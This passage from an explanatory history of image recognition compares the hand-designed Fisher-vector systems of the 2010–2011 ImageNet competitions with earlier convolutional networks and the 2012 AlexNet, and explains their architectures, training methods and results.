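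The extra length helped most when there were many categories. Sánchez and Perronnin, in *High-Dimensional Signature Compression for Large-Scale Image Classification*, divided the 2010 competition's 1,000 categories into smaller groups and tested short and long vectors on each, using whole images without a pyramid. The last two columns give top-5 accuracy:

| Clouds | Numbers per image | 10 categories | 1,000 categories |
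|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,048 | 97.5% | 32.7% |
| 256 | 32,768 | 98.2% | 46.2% |

The third column leaves little room for improvement because five guesses are generous when there are only ten categories. The two researchers also varied the number of images, using pictures of 18 kinds of object from the photo site Flickr. They scored the results by average precision, a measure out of 100 that rewards ranking the pictures that contain an object ahead of those that don't. Going from 45,000 training images to 926,000 raised the score by only 0.6 points for the short vectors but by 5.3 for the long ones. More photographs could therefore improve hand-designed systems if the description of each image was detailed enough.

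The long vectors were hard to store. With eight regions, each image's vector had 262,144 numbers and took up about a megabyte at four bytes per number. According to XRCE's workshop slides, *Improved Fisher Vector for Large Scale Image Classification* (Sánchez, Perronnin and Mensink, 2010), the vectors for all the training, validation and test images came to 1.4 terabytes for SIFT alone. The team's computer had 16 processing units, but with uncompressed data it kept only about one of them busy because it spent most of its time reading from disk.

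XRCE solved this with product quantisation, which compresses a vector by replacing short stretches of it with entries from a small codebook. A single codebook for complete vectors was impossible, because even one bit for each of the 262,144 numbers would have required 2^262,144 entries. So the program cuts the vector into groups of eight numbers, each with its own codebook of 256 typical groups, and stores only the number of the closest entry for each group. Eight numbers originally take 256 bits, and an entry number from 0 to 255 takes eight, so the data shrink by a factor of 32.

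A second saving brought the compression factor to 64. If no patch in the image belongs to a cloud, all 128 of the cloud's values are zero, and a single bit can record this. This removed about half the values. The training images now took 20 gigabytes and fitted in the computer's memory. During training, the program unpacked one vector at a time and discarded the unpacked copy after using it.

Compressing the vectors to one bit per number lowered average precision only from 58.3 to 57.3 on the PASCAL VOC 2007 images. Sánchez and Perronnin also tried shortening the vectors by summing random groups of values. An eightfold reduction lowered the score to 55.2, about the same as leaving out the spatial pyramid. On the 2010 competition data, full vectors without a pyramid reached a top-5 accuracy of 46.2%, and the eight-region vectors, compressed 64-fold, reached 56.1%.

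### Training 1,000 classifiers

Both teams ended with linear support vector machines, or SVMs, which give an image with the list x a score of w·x + b. For the monarch butterfly classifier, let y = 1 for pictures of monarchs and y = −1 for all others. The loss for one image is

(λ/2) × |w|² + max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b))

The first term discourages large weights. An image adds nothing to the second term if it is on the correct side by a margin of at least 1. A photograph of a monarch with a score of 1.5 adds nothing, one with a score of 0.4 adds 0.6, and a photograph of a trolleybus with a score of 0.4 adds 1.4. To classify a new photograph, the program computes all 1,000 scores and returns the five classes with the highest scores as its guesses.

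Earlier winners of PASCAL VOC had used nonlinear SVMs, which can draw curved boundaries between classes. According to Sánchez and colleagues, their training time grows between the square and the cube of the number of images. The 2010 competition had about 120 times as many training images as that year's VOC, so the same method would have taken about 14,400 times as long even if the time grew only with the square. A linear SVM's training time grows only in proportion to the number of images. The codings described above made up for the simpler classifier by turning each image into a list long enough for flat boundaries to separate the classes reasonably well.

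Linear training was still slow at this scale. Lin and colleagues tried a standard program on a reduced set of 80 gigabytes and had no useful results after two weeks, and their largest set was 1.37 terabytes. They turned to stochastic gradient descent, the same method that trains neural networks, but averaged the weights from all steps to get the final weights, so that random errors in individual steps tended to cancel out. Training on a set of about one terabyte took five passes through the images, or about four days on three eight-core machines. They estimated that it would have taken weeks or months without averaging.

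XRCE instead saved time by training each classifier on only a sample of the negative examples. About one training image in a thousand showed any given category, so the classifier for monarchs had some 1,260 positive examples and more than a million negative ones. Each pass used all the positives and an equal number of randomly chosen negatives. After 50 passes, a classifier had trained on about 5% of the negatives. Ten times as many passes improved accuracy by only one or two percentage points.

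### The results

| 2010 entry | Top-5 error | Method |
|---|---|---|
| NEC-UIUC | 28.2% | SIFT/HOG and LBP, two codings, linear SVMs |
| XRCE | 33.6% | Fisher vectors, linear SVMs |
| University of Tokyo | 44.6% | visual words with several shape and colour features |
| UC Irvine | 46.6% | visual words with colour, approximate nonlinear SVM |
| MIT (Hminmax) | 54.4% | layered model combined with visual words |

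The top two teams were more than ten points ahead of the rest, and both kept more information about each patch than a count of visual words does. The entries also differed in other ways. UC Irvine, for example, used only the first 400 training images of each category.

NEC-UIUC beat XRCE by combining several descriptions of each image. With only one coding method, its error was 34.6%, slightly worse than XRCE's. Averaging classifiers based on two coding methods reduced the error to 28.8%, and tuning the combination reduced it to 28.2%. The final system used six sets of features and took about a week to train on twelve eight-core machines.

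The Hminmax entry belonged to a family of layered models inspired by the visual cortex. Like convolutional networks, these models alternate between matching small patterns and pooling, but they usually take their patterns from sampled image patches instead of learning them by backpropagation. The entry's 54.4% error is a poor measure of how good the layers were, because the MIT team had combined all its features with a separate bag-of-words classifier. The best entry without that classifier had an error of 57.1%, and the classifier alone had 73.1%.

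For 2011, XRCE enlarged its system. Sánchez and Perronnin describe a version with 10,000 patches per image, 1,024 clouds and four regions, which makes 2 × 1,024 × 64 × 4 = 524,288 numbers for each type of descriptor. On the 2010 test images, SIFT alone gave a top-5 accuracy of 67.9%. Adding a second set of vectors based on colour raised it to 74.3%, an error of 25.7%. XRCE's official error on the 2011 test was 25.8%. The organisers had replaced nearly a third of the categories between the two tests, but the similar errors suggest that most of the year's improvement on 28.2% came from the method rather than the change in categories. Russakovsky and colleagues report errors of 31.0%, 36.0% and 50.5% for the other three entries in 2011.

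The same approach worked with more categories. XRCE tested its system on 10,184 ImageNet categories, with about nine million images split between training and testing. The system's first guess was correct for 16.7% of the test images, compared with a previous best of 6.4%.

Accuracy varied widely between categories. In 2010 NEC-UIUC's five guesses included the right answer for 99.3% of odometer images and 98.0% of monarch butterfly images, but for only 14.0% of China tree images and 20.0% of logwood tree images. The average error over all entries was 62% for both trees and dogs, compared with 46% for vehicles, according to slides by the ImageNet organisers.

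### What people designed and what the system learned

Hand-designed systems learned a great deal from data. With 524,288 numbers per image and 1,000 categories, XRCE's classifiers for one type of descriptor had 524 million weights, almost nine times as many as AlexNet. The main difference was in which parts of the system the labels could affect:

| Step | People chose | The program fitted | Labels used |
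|---|---|---|---|
| SIFT, HOG, LBP | the whole procedure | nothing | no |
| Principal component analysis | how many numbers to keep | the combinations | no |
| Codebook or Gaussian mixture | its form and size | codewords, or means and variances | no |
| Spatial pyramid | the regions | nothing | no |
| Compression | group size | typical groups | no |
| Linear SVMs | the loss | all weights | yes |

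Suppose the monarch classifier gives a photograph of a monarch a score of 0.4, for a loss of 0.6. Training adjusts the classifier's weights to reduce the loss. One could also compute how the loss would change with each number in the image's description, which would show how to improve it. Backpropagation passes this information to the layer below. The competition systems didn't compute it, so classification mistakes never changed the codebook or SIFT.

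Standard SIFT, for example, works on a grey image, so two patches that differ in colour but have the same brightness get the same descriptor. A classifier trained only on SIFT could not learn that a monarch's wings are orange, however many labelled monarchs it was given. People had to notice the gap and add a colour descriptor, which improved XRCE's accuracy by 6.4 points. Some of that gain probably came from averaging two classifiers, which often helps even when neither uses new information.

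Errors did affect the features indirectly, because researchers looked at validation scores and changed their designs. The square roots in the Fisher vector, for example, came from such experiments. But a person can try perhaps a few dozen settings this way, whereas backpropagation calculates a correction for millions of weights at every step.

### Why researchers preferred this design

Until 2010 there were good reasons to build features without using labels. Labelled photographs were scarce, and even the 2010 VOC task had only about 10,000 for training. With so few examples, a network that had to learn its own features could easily memorise the training set. SIFT needed no labelled images, and the codebook could be fitted to any images.

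Training a linear SVM is also a convex problem. On a convex loss, the point halfway between two sets of weights never has a higher loss than the average of the two, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a valley that is not the lowest. The small network from the introduction, with input 2, correct answer 3 and two weights in a chain, is not convex. Weights of 0.5 and 3 give the right answer, as do weights of 3 and 0.5, but halfway between them, at 1.75 and 1.75, the output is 6.125 and the loss is 4.9. With an SVM, two teams that used the same features and the same loss could expect nearly the same classifier if they trained for long enough, so they could attribute a poor result to the features rather than to unlucky starting weights.

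The separate steps were also easy to understand and replace. Each number in a SIFT descriptor represents the strength of brightness changes in one direction in one part of a patch. Researchers could explain why the descriptor should tolerate a change of lighting, and test whether it did. They could swap one coding method for another without changing the other steps, as Sánchez and Perronnin did when they measured the effect of longer vectors. This led to steady progress, which PASCAL VOC had rewarded for years.

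ImageNet weakened the argument from scarce labels but not the other two, and a team with a working system had reason to keep improving it. But gains were getting harder to find. In 2012, with more dog breeds in the test, the best Fisher vector entries had errors of 26 to 27%. NEC-UIUC had ended its 2010 presentation with "Long way to go", next to its worst results on trees. It listed more data and better features as the remedies. The better features included "hierarchical coding", which builds descriptions in several layers, and "discriminative coding", which uses the labels to fit them.

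## Neural networks before 2012 and why most vision researchers set them aside

NEC-UIUC wanted a method that already existed, the convolutional network. It describes an image in several layers and uses the labels to fit every layer, and machines had used it to read bank cheques since the 1990s. Few vision researchers expected it to work on photographs, and they were mostly right given the data and computers they had.

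### From the Neocognitron to handwritten digits

Kunihiko Fukushima proposed the basic design in 1979, in a network called the Neocognitron. He based it on David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's studies of the visual cortex of cats. They had found simple cells, which respond to an edge or bar at one particular spot, and complex cells, which respond to it anywhere in a small area. Fukushima alternated layers modeled on the two kinds of cell, much as later networks alternate convolution and pooling. The Neocognitron learned its filters without labels, so its features, like the codebooks of 2010, could not improve in response to a wrong answer.

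Backpropagation removed that limitation. In *2011: DanNet Triggers Deep CNN Revolution*, Schmidhuber (2021) credits Alex Waibel with first combining backpropagation with shared weights, in a 1987 network for speech. In 1989 Yann LeCun's group at AT&T Bell Laboratories trained a convolutional network to read handwritten zip codes. The best-known successor to that network, LeNet-5, dates from 1998.

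Convolutional networks did very well on handwritten digits. The standard test was MNIST, which has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of single digits. *Deep Learning* (LeCun, 2008) reports an error of 0.62% for convolutional networks and 1.40% for SVMs. When both were also trained on distorted copies of the digits, the errors fell to 0.40% and 0.67%.

An MNIST image has only 28 × 28 = 784 numbers, far fewer than an ordinary colour photograph. *A Taxonomy of Deep Convolutional Neural Nets for Computer Vision* (2016) attributes the decline of neural networks to the difficulty of scaling them up with the memory, hardware and training data of the time. By 2008 many researchers had moved to support vector machines, according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*.

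Vision researchers were also uninterested in neural networks because they believed that cleaner data or slightly better features did more for accuracy than any learning algorithm. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) calls this belief justified. It also points out that comparisons between networks and other methods were uneven, because the networks took raw pixels as input and nobody would have used the other methods that way.

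### Vanishing gradients

The best-known technical objection concerned networks with many layers. As in the earlier example with two weights, backpropagation computes the gradient for an early layer by multiplying factors from the layers it passes through on the way back. Each layer contributes a weight and the slope of the unit's nonlinear function.

The ReLU has a slope of 1 for positive inputs, but older networks mostly used S-shaped functions. One of these, the sigmoid 1/(1 + e^−z), squeezes any sum z into the range from 0 to 1. If the unit's output is s, the slope is s(1 − s). That is 0.25 at best, when s = 0.5, and only 0.09 when s = 0.9. With one unit per layer and all weights equal to 1, the products are:

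| Layers passed | Sigmoid, s = 0.5 | Sigmoid, s = 0.9 | ReLU, positive input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.0007 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.001 | 0.000006 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.000001 | 0.00000000003 | 1 |

After ten layers the correction is at most about a millionth of its original size, so the early layers hardly change while the last ones learn. Making the weights larger can cause the opposite problem. With weights of 8, the correction can double at each layer and grow 1,024-fold over ten layers. ReLUs alone don't solve the problem, since weights of 0.5 would still shrink the correction to about a thousandth.

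Sepp Hochreiter had described the vanishing gradient problem in 1991. Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010), in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, wrote that successfully trained deep networks either had few weights, because they shared them as LeCun's did, or used a special procedure to set their starting weights. They asked whether other deep networks really could not learn or just needed more training time, since few people had been able to wait long enough to find out.

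### Local minima, small datasets and slow computers

Training a neural network is not a convex problem, and theorists could not rule out that unlucky starting weights would lead to a bad result. In *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification* (2011), Cireşan, Meier and colleagues trained the same network 100 times from different starting weights on NORB, a collection of stereo photographs of toys. The error ranged from 1.72% to 3.69%.

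The spread on NORB was large, but its training set had only five different toys per class. The group later trained another network four times on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class, and the errors were between 15.6% and 16.2%. The comparison is rough because the datasets differ in other ways too, but starting weights mattered much less on CIFAR-10. A team could reduce the remaining risk by training several networks and averaging their outputs.

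The shortage of labelled photographs was a stronger objection. LeCun (2009), in *Learning Invariant Feature Hierarchies*, reported a test on Caltech 101 with 30 training images per category, or about 3,000 images. A convolutional network trained only with labels classified 29.0% of the test images correctly, compared with 64.6% for SIFT features with an SVM. Convolutional networks also performed worse on small datasets than deformable part models, which represent an object as parts that can shift slightly relative to one another. *Computer Vision and Its Relationship to Cognitive Science* (2026) gives this weaker performance as the reason for vision researchers' scepticism.

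Dotan and Milli (2019), in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, describe two methods, one more accurate when data are scarce and the other when data are plentiful. A field that tests everything on small datasets will prefer the first. Vision researchers who set networks aside because of results on Caltech 101 interpreted those results correctly, but could not infer from them how networks would perform with 400 times as many photographs.

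Slow computers were the other real obstacle. In *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification*, Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber (2012) estimated that a fast desktop processor of 2011 was more than 60,000 times as fast as one from 1991, and that a graphics card added a further factor of 50 to 100. Even the lower figures imply a combined speedup of three million times, so a network that trained in one day on their equipment would have needed over 8,000 years on a 1991 PC.

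### Pretraining one layer at a time

In 2006 Geoffrey Hinton's group in Toronto revived interest in deep networks with a training method that avoided several of these problems. They trained the layers one after another on unlabelled data before using any labels. LeCun's and Yoshua Bengio's groups soon developed their own versions.

LeCun's 2009 slides describe the procedure with pairs of modules. An encoder turns its input into a code, and a decoder approximately reconstructs the input from that code. Suppose the input is two neighbouring pixels and the code can hold only one number. The encoder could output their average, and the decoder could use it for both pixels. The pair (4, 6) would become (5, 5), with a squared error of 1 + 1 = 2, while (0, 10) would also become (5, 5), with a squared error of 25 + 25 = 50. Neighbouring pixels in photographs usually have similar values, so averaging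 works well for most pairs, and gradient descent can find this solution without labels. If the code could hold both numbers, the encoder could copy them without learning anything about photographs.

A whole network takes four steps:

1. Train the first encoder and decoder on images.
2. Discard the decoder, feed the encoder's codes to a second pair, and train that pair in the same way. Repeat for further layers.
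3. Discard the last decoder and train a classifier on the final codes, using labels.
4. If desired, adjust all the layers together with backpropagation.

Hinton stacked his modules, called restricted Boltzmann machines, in the same way, but their units were either on or off. Each layer's training signal came from its own decoder, so the signal did not have to pass through the layers above. Most of the learning needed no labels, and the final round of backpropagation started from weights that already captured some of the structure of images.

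The slides also contain evidence that pretraining was not the main ingredient. LeCun's group, which included Kevin Jarrett, tested a network with one layer of 64 filters on Caltech 101. They varied two simple operations after the filters: rectification, which here meant dropping the minus signs, and normalisation, which evens out local differences in contrast. The table gives the share of test images classified correctly:

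| | Without rectification | With rectification |
|---|---|---|
| Without normalisation | 14.5% | 50.0% |
| With normalisation | 44.3% | 54.2% |

The line-detecting filter from the introduction shows how rectification can help. Its output for an image with a line was −30, 60, −30, 0. A network that pools by averaging gets 0 from these four values, the same as for a black image. If rectification removes the minus signs first, the average is 30.

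Pretraining the filters made only a small difference once both operations were in place, and random filters did about as well. A different classifier raised the result to 65.0%, which only matched SIFT and so gave researchers no reason to switch. Still, the improvement showed that the earlier 29.0% was partly due to poor design, not only to too few labels. LeCun's slide about having too many parameters to learn includes the words "or so we thought".

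In November 2011, Jarrett, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues noted recent results indicating that pretraining added little to purely supervised learning when a network used the right nonlinear functions. Their paper, *What is the Best Feature Learning Procedure in Hierarchical Recognition Architectures?*, was not published until 2016. Xavier Glorot, Antoine Bordes and Bengio had reported in 2011 that networks of rectified units did not need pretraining when labelled examples were plentiful.

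### Plain backpropagation on graphics cards

Dan Cireşan and his colleagues worked in Jürgen Schmidhuber's group at IDSIA, a research institute in Lugano, Switzerland. In 2010 they reduced training time by using a graphics card, a chip for video games that performs the same simple calculation on many numbers at once. Their card ran backpropagation 40 times as fast as an ordinary processor. Until 2007, anyone who wanted to use such a card for other work had to translate the problem into drawing operations. That year Nvidia released CUDA, a general programming language for its cards.

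They trained plain networks, without convolution or pretraining, on MNIST. Three of the five were:

| Hidden layers | Weights | Test error | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 million | 0.49% | 23 hours |
| 5 | 12.1 million | 0.35% | 115 hours |
| 9 | 8.9 million | 0.44% | 108 hours |

The best network would have taken about six months to train at a fortieth of the speed. To prevent overfitting, the program rotated, stretched and warped the digits in new ways before each pass, so the network rarely trained on the same image twice.

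The plain network misclassified four fewer of the 10,000 digits than the previous best, a convolutional network with pretraining and an error rate of 0.39%. That difference is too small to show that the plain network was better, but it was clearly no worse. Deep networks could learn by backpropagation alone, at least on digits. Instead of ReLUs, the network used units with an S-shaped function scaled to a slope of up to 1.14, so the corrections did not have to shrink at every layer. Vanishing gradients had thus proved manageable before AlexNet used ReLUs, which made its training several times faster.

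In 2011 the group moved to convolutional networks and reported the best published error rates on NORB (2.53%) and CIFAR-10 (19.51%). The NORB result depended partly on fixed, hand-designed filters that extract contrast, placed in front of the learned ones. They cut the average error of a network trained on slightly shifted copies of the images from 4.71% to 2.53%. Such filters had little or no effect on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The group suspected that they helped on NORB because its training images varied so little.

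In their 2012 paper, they averaged the predictions of several networks. Thirty-five networks together made 23 mistakes on the 10,000 MNIST test digits, an error rate of 0.23%, compared with about 0.2% for people. On CIFAR-10, eight networks together had an error rate of 11.21%. Randomly shifting the training images was important there too, with shifts of up to 5% cutting a single network's error rate from 28% to 20%.

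The same paper included a much larger task, with 3,755 Chinese characters and 938,679 training images, almost three quarters as many as in the ImageNet competition. The network misclassified 6.5% of scanned characters, compared with 10.01% for the best earlier method, which used hand-designed features. Training took a few days on a graphics card and would have taken over a year without one. By early 2012, supervised networks had beaten hand-designed features with a training set nearly as large as the competition's, though only on small images of isolated characters.

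### The contests of 2011 and 2012

Schmidhuber lists four contests that his group's convolutional networks won before AlexNet's victory:

- Chinese handwriting, 15 May 2011
- German traffic signs, August 2011 (he gives both the 2nd and the 6th)
- Segmentation, which means dividing an image into its separate structures, in spring 2012 (he gives both 1 March and May)
- Finding dividing cells in images of breast cancer tissue, 10 September 2012

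He gives a score only for the traffic signs, and the organisers of that contest published a full account. Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues (2012), in *Man vs. Computer*, had filmed about ten hours of driving in Germany and cut out 51,840 images of signs in 43 classes. They kept all images of the same physical sign in either the training set or the test set, so that a system could not succeed by remembering a particular sign. The final results on 12,630 test images were:

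| Entry | Correct | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Schmidhuber's group | 99.46% | committee of 25 convolutional networks |
| Best person | 99.22% | |
| Average person | 98.84% | |
| Sermanet and LeCun | 98.31% | one convolutional network |
| CAOR | 96.14% | HOG features, 500 decision trees |
| Organisers' baseline | 95.68% | HOG features, linear classifier |

Schmidhuber's claim that his network was twice as good as people at recognising traffic signs is true of the average human score, an error of 1.16% against the network's 0.54%. That average comes from 32 people who divided the test images among themselves. The organisers also tested eight people on a small sample and had the best of them label all 12,630 test images. That person made only about 30 more mistakes than the network. More than 15% of the network's mistakes came from one overexposed sign, of a type that people find easy.

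The lower rows matter more for comparing learned and hand-designed features. Both convolutional entries beat both HOG entries by over two percentage points, a year before a convolutional network beat hand-designed features on ImageNet. In the preliminary round, Schmidhuber's group had combined convolutional networks with plain networks that used HOG features. For the final, the group replaced the plain networks with more convolutional ones, which worked better. But the signs were already cropped, and signs are designed to be easy to tell apart, so even a linear baseline that needed little computation got over 95% right. A vision researcher could reasonably doubt that the ranking would hold on a harder task, such as distinguishing 120 breeds of dog.

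### Speech, small photographs and the mood in 2012

*CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* (Hsu, 2025) reports that the Toronto group had its first successes with graphics cards in speech recognition. To identify the speech sound in a short slice of a recording, speech systems had long used Gaussian mixtures, the same kind of model that XRCE fitted to image patches. LeCun (2013) dates the arrival of deep networks in speech recognition to 2010. Learned features had clearly displaced an established method, but on sound rather than images.

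Alex Krizhevsky, a graduate student in the group, wrote cuda-convnet, a program that trained convolutional networks on graphics cards. He used it on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs measuring only 32 by 32 pixels. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* reports an 11% error on CIFAR-10 for a four-layer network, about the same as the Swiss committee of eight. Google was still pursuing learning without labels. In 2012 it used 16,000 processors to train a network on unlabelled video frames, and the network could then be used to recognise cats.

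None of this had yet persuaded most vision researchers. In their 2017 prologue, Krizhevsky and his co-authors recall that around 2012 the leading vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators because it used neural networks and therefore gave no insight into how to design a vision system. Krizhevsky and his co-authors sided with LeCun and only summarize the reviewers' reasoning, but the complaint fits a field whose members valued designs they could explain. Sermanet and LeCun partly conceded the point in their traffic-sign paper, writing that finding the best network design for a task "remains mainly empirical".

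## The network that won in 2012

In 2011 Ilya Sutskever, a graduate student in Hinton's group, persuaded his fellow student Alex Krizhevsky to train a convolutional network on ImageNet. Sutskever believed that neural networks would keep improving with more data, which ImageNet could now supply. Krizhevsky extended his cuda-convnet program to run on more than one graphics card. He then spent about a year adjusting the network and retraining it on a computer in his bedroom at his parents' house.

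Hsu wrote this account for the Computer History Museum in California, with help from Krizhevsky and Hinton. Hinton, who supervised the project and later won a Nobel Prize, told the museum that Sutskever thought they should do it and that Krizhevsky made it work.

The design was still changing in 2012. *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012), which Hinton, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and two colleagues published in July, describes a version with seven layers of weights. An early abstract of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* reports a network with 500,000 units and a top-5 error of 18.9% on the 2010 test images. The final paper reports eight layers, 650,000 units and an error of 17.0%. Teams received the 2012 training images on 16 June and had until 30 September to submit (ImageNet, 2012).

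### Eight layers

The team shrank each photograph until its shorter side measured 256 pixels, then cut out the central square. This discards a quarter of an 800 by 600 picture. They then subtracted the average training image and did nothing else to the pixels. The network took a slightly smaller patch of the square as its input, with no SIFT, colour descriptors or other hand-designed features.

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* gives the size of every layer, from which one can work out the weights and the number of multiplications for one image:

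| Layer | Filters or units | Output | Weights | Multiplications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, convolutional | 96 filters of 11 × 11 × 3 | 55 × 55 × 96 | 34,848 | 105 million |
| 2, convolutional | 256 filters of 5 × 5 × 48 | 27 × 27 × 256 | 307,200 | 224 million |
| 3, convolutional | 384 filters of 3 × 3 × 256 | 13 × 13 × 384 | 884,736 | 150 million |
| 4, convolutional | 384 filters of 3 × 3 × 192 | 13 × 13 × 384 | 663,552 | 112 million |
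| 5, convolutional | 256 filters of 3 × 3 × 192 | 13 × 13 × 256 | 442,368 | 75 million |
| 6, fully connected | 4,096 units | 4,096 | 37,748,736 | 38 million |
| 7, fully connected | 4,096 units | 4,096 | 16,777,216 | 17 million |
| 8, fully connected | 1,000 units | 1,000 | 4,096,000 | 4 million |

The network has just under 61 million weights. Max pooling after layers 1, 2 and 5 shrinks the grids, and the last layer produces one score per category.

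Each filter in the first layer covers 11 by 11 pixels in three colours, so it has 363 weights, and the layer's 96 filters have 34,848 in total. The program moves the filters four pixels at a time and uses the same weights at all 55 × 55 positions. If each of the layer's 290,400 units instead had its own weight for every number in a 224 by 224 colour image, the layer would need about 44 billion weights.

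The sixth layer doesn't share weights. Pooling after layer 5 leaves a 6 by 6 grid for each of the 256 filters, or 9,216 numbers, and each of the sixth layer's 4,096 units has a separate weight for every number. That makes 9,216 × 4,096 = 37,748,736 weights, 62% of the network's total. The five convolutional layers together have only 4% of the weights but account for 92% of the multiplications, because the program reuses each filter many times.

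A layer with few weights can still matter a great deal. When the team removed any one of the middle convolutional layers, top-1 accuracy fell by about two percentage points. They wrote that each convolutional layer held no more than 1% of the weights. The layer sizes they reported put the third at 1.5% and the fourth at 1.1%, but these shares are still small.

A more confusing error in the paper is the input size, which it gives as 224 by 224 pixels. Filters 11 pixels wide that move four pixels at a time would then fit across the image (224 − 11)/4 + 1 = 54.25 times. According to Stanford course notes quoted on Stack Exchange, this cannot be right, and a width of 227 gives exactly 55.

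### Rectified units and two graphics cards

The paper ranks the network's unusual features by importance, with ReLUs first. In a test on CIFAR-10, a four-layer network reached a training error of 25% with ReLUs in a sixth of the passes it needed with an S-shaped function. The team picked the fastest learning rate for each version separately, so the comparison was fair to the older function.

Training AlexNet took five to six days. If it had taken six times as long, each run would have lasted about a month, and one computer could have completed about eleven runs a year instead of more than sixty. These figures are rough because the speedup varies between networks, but the project needed short runs because it depended on repeated adjustment.

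The network the team wanted was too large for the three gigabytes of memory on one Nvidia GTX 580 card, so they split it across two, putting half of the filters in each layer on each card. To reduce communication between the cards, they had layers 2, 4 and 5 use only the previous layer's outputs on the same card. Each filter in layer 2 therefore has a depth of 48, although layer 1 has 96 filters. Layer 3 and the fully connected layers used outputs from both cards.

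The split led to different first-layer filters on the two cards. Those on one card responded mostly to edges and stripes regardless of colour, while most of those on the other responded to particular colours. This happened in every run, whatever the starting weights. The specialisation arose during training without anyone assigning colour to one card, whereas XRCE's researchers had needed to add a colour descriptor by hand.

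### Preventing overfitting

Naming one category out of 1,000 takes about ten bits of information, so the labels on 1.2 million images carry about 12 million bits. The network had five times that many weights, and the team found that it overfitted badly without countermeasures.

The team added two kinds of altered image to the training data. For the first, they cut a random 224 by 224 patch from each 256 by 256 square and flipped it left to right half the time. By the paper's count, 32 × 32 positions and two orientations give 2,048 versions of each image. These versions are so similar that they help much less than 2,048 new photographs would, but without them the team would have had to use a much smaller network. An ordinary processor prepared the patches while the graphics cards worked on the previous batch, so this step added no time to training.

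The second kind of alteration changed the colours. The program found the main ways in which red, green and blue values vary together across the training set, then added a small random amount of each to every pixel of an image, with new amounts each time the image was used. This roughly imitates a change in the brightness or colour of the light. SIFT's designer had written a rule to cancel out changes in lighting. The network's designers also decided that lighting should not matter, but they expressed this through the training examples and left the network to learn a suitable rule.

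Dropout altered the network instead of the images. For each training image, it set the output of each unit in layers 6 and 7 to zero with probability one half. The dropped units took no part in the forward pass or backpropagation, so no unit could rely on the presence of any particular other unit.

During testing, the program uses all the units but halves their outputs. Suppose a unit adds two inputs, 4 and 2, each with a weight of 1. During training, dropout makes the sum 6, 4, 2 or 0 with equal probability, an average of 3. With both inputs halved, the sum is 2 + 1 = 3. The 8,192 units in the two layers can drop out in 2^8192 combinations, each of which leaves a different network with the same shared weights. Using the full network with halved outputs approximates an average over these networks without having to train them separately.

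The July paper reports that adding fully connected layers with many weights greatly improved the ImageNet network when it was trained with dropout, but made it worse without dropout. Dropout also roughly doubled the number of training steps AlexNet needed.

### How the team trained it

The team used stochastic gradient descent with batches of 128 images, and added two terms to the basic rule. If g is the average derivative of the loss for one weight over a batch, ε is the learning rate and v starts at zero, each update is:

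v := 0.9 × v − 0.0005 × ε × w − ε × g

w := w + v

The 0.9 is the momentum, which carries 90% of the previous step into the next one. Suppose the middle term is left out and ε is 0.01. If g is −1 for every batch, the steps grow from 0.010 to 0.019 to 0.027 and approach 0.1. If g alternates between −1 and 1, the steps shrink in size to about 0.005. A weight therefore moves faster when the batches agree on its direction than when they don't.

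The middle term is weight decay, which pulls each weight towards zero. Its factor is small, but it applies at every batch, and a pass through the training set has about 10,000 batches. At the initial learning rate, a weight that received no other corrections would lose about 40% of its value in one pass. People normally use weight decay to reduce overfitting, but the team found that it also lowered the error on the training images.

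Krizhevsky and his colleagues started with a learning rate of 0.01. They divided it by ten three times, each time after the validation error stopped improving. Training took about 90 passes through the training images, or about 900,000 updates to the network's weights.

The starting weights were random numbers with a standard deviation of 0.01. In layers 2, 4, 5, 6 and 7, the team added to each unit's weighted sum a constant that started at 1 and could change during training. This helped more units learn early on, because a ReLU learns nothing from an image that gives it a negative input. If all 9,216 inputs to layer 6 were 1, for example, the units' weighted sums would have a standard deviation of 0.01 × √9,216 = 0.96, and half would be negative. Adding 1 would make about 85% of them positive.

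There was no pretraining on unlabelled images. The team expected that it would help, but left it out to keep the experiments simple.

### What each part contributed

The team measured several parts by training a network with and without them. All but the last of these results come from the single-network experiments, and the last is for the 2012 validation images:

| Change | Reduction in top-1 error | Reduction in top-5 error |
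|---|---|---|
| Two cards with twice the filters, instead of one card | 1.7 points | 1.2 points |
| Response normalisation | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Overlapping pooling | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Random colour changes | over 1 | not given |
| Averaging over ten patches of each test image | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Averaging five networks | 2.6 | 1.8 |

The one-card network in the first row had half as many filters as AlexNet in most convolutional layers, but its last convolutional layer and fully connected layers were full size. Because it was more than half as large as AlexNet, the comparison probably understates the benefit of doubling the whole network.

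Response normalisation reduces a unit's output when other filters also respond strongly at the same position. If a is the unit's output and S is the sum of the squared outputs of five neighbouring filters, including the unit's own, the new output is a / (2 + 0.0001 × S)^0.75. An output of 100 becomes 44 if the other four outputs are zero, but 23 if they are also 100. Overlapping pooling takes the largest value in each three-by-three block, with blocks starting every two positions, so adjacent blocks overlap by one row or column.

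To classify each test image, the program averaged its predictions for ten patches: the four corners, the centre, and the mirror images of these five.

The table has no entries for ReLUs, dropout or random patches. The team considered them necessary to train a network this large, so the paper includes no full-size network without them for comparison.

The first three rows and the ten patches add up to 4.0 points of top-5 error. On the 2010 test images, the best published error from hand-designed features was 25.7%, 8.7 points worse than AlexNet. Gains measured separately may not add up when combined, but these figures suggest that a plainer large network would still have won. Most of the advantage seems to have come from using a deep convolutional network with enough data and training, rather than from the refinements.

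### What people still chose

The network's designers chose the number of layers, the size and number of the filters, the distance between filter positions, and where the two graphics cards exchanged data. They used the validation images to set the constants in the normalisation formula, and lowered the learning rate by hand. These choices determined how to build and train a network that would learn its own description of a photograph, whereas the designers of a Fisher vector system chose how to describe the photograph themselves.

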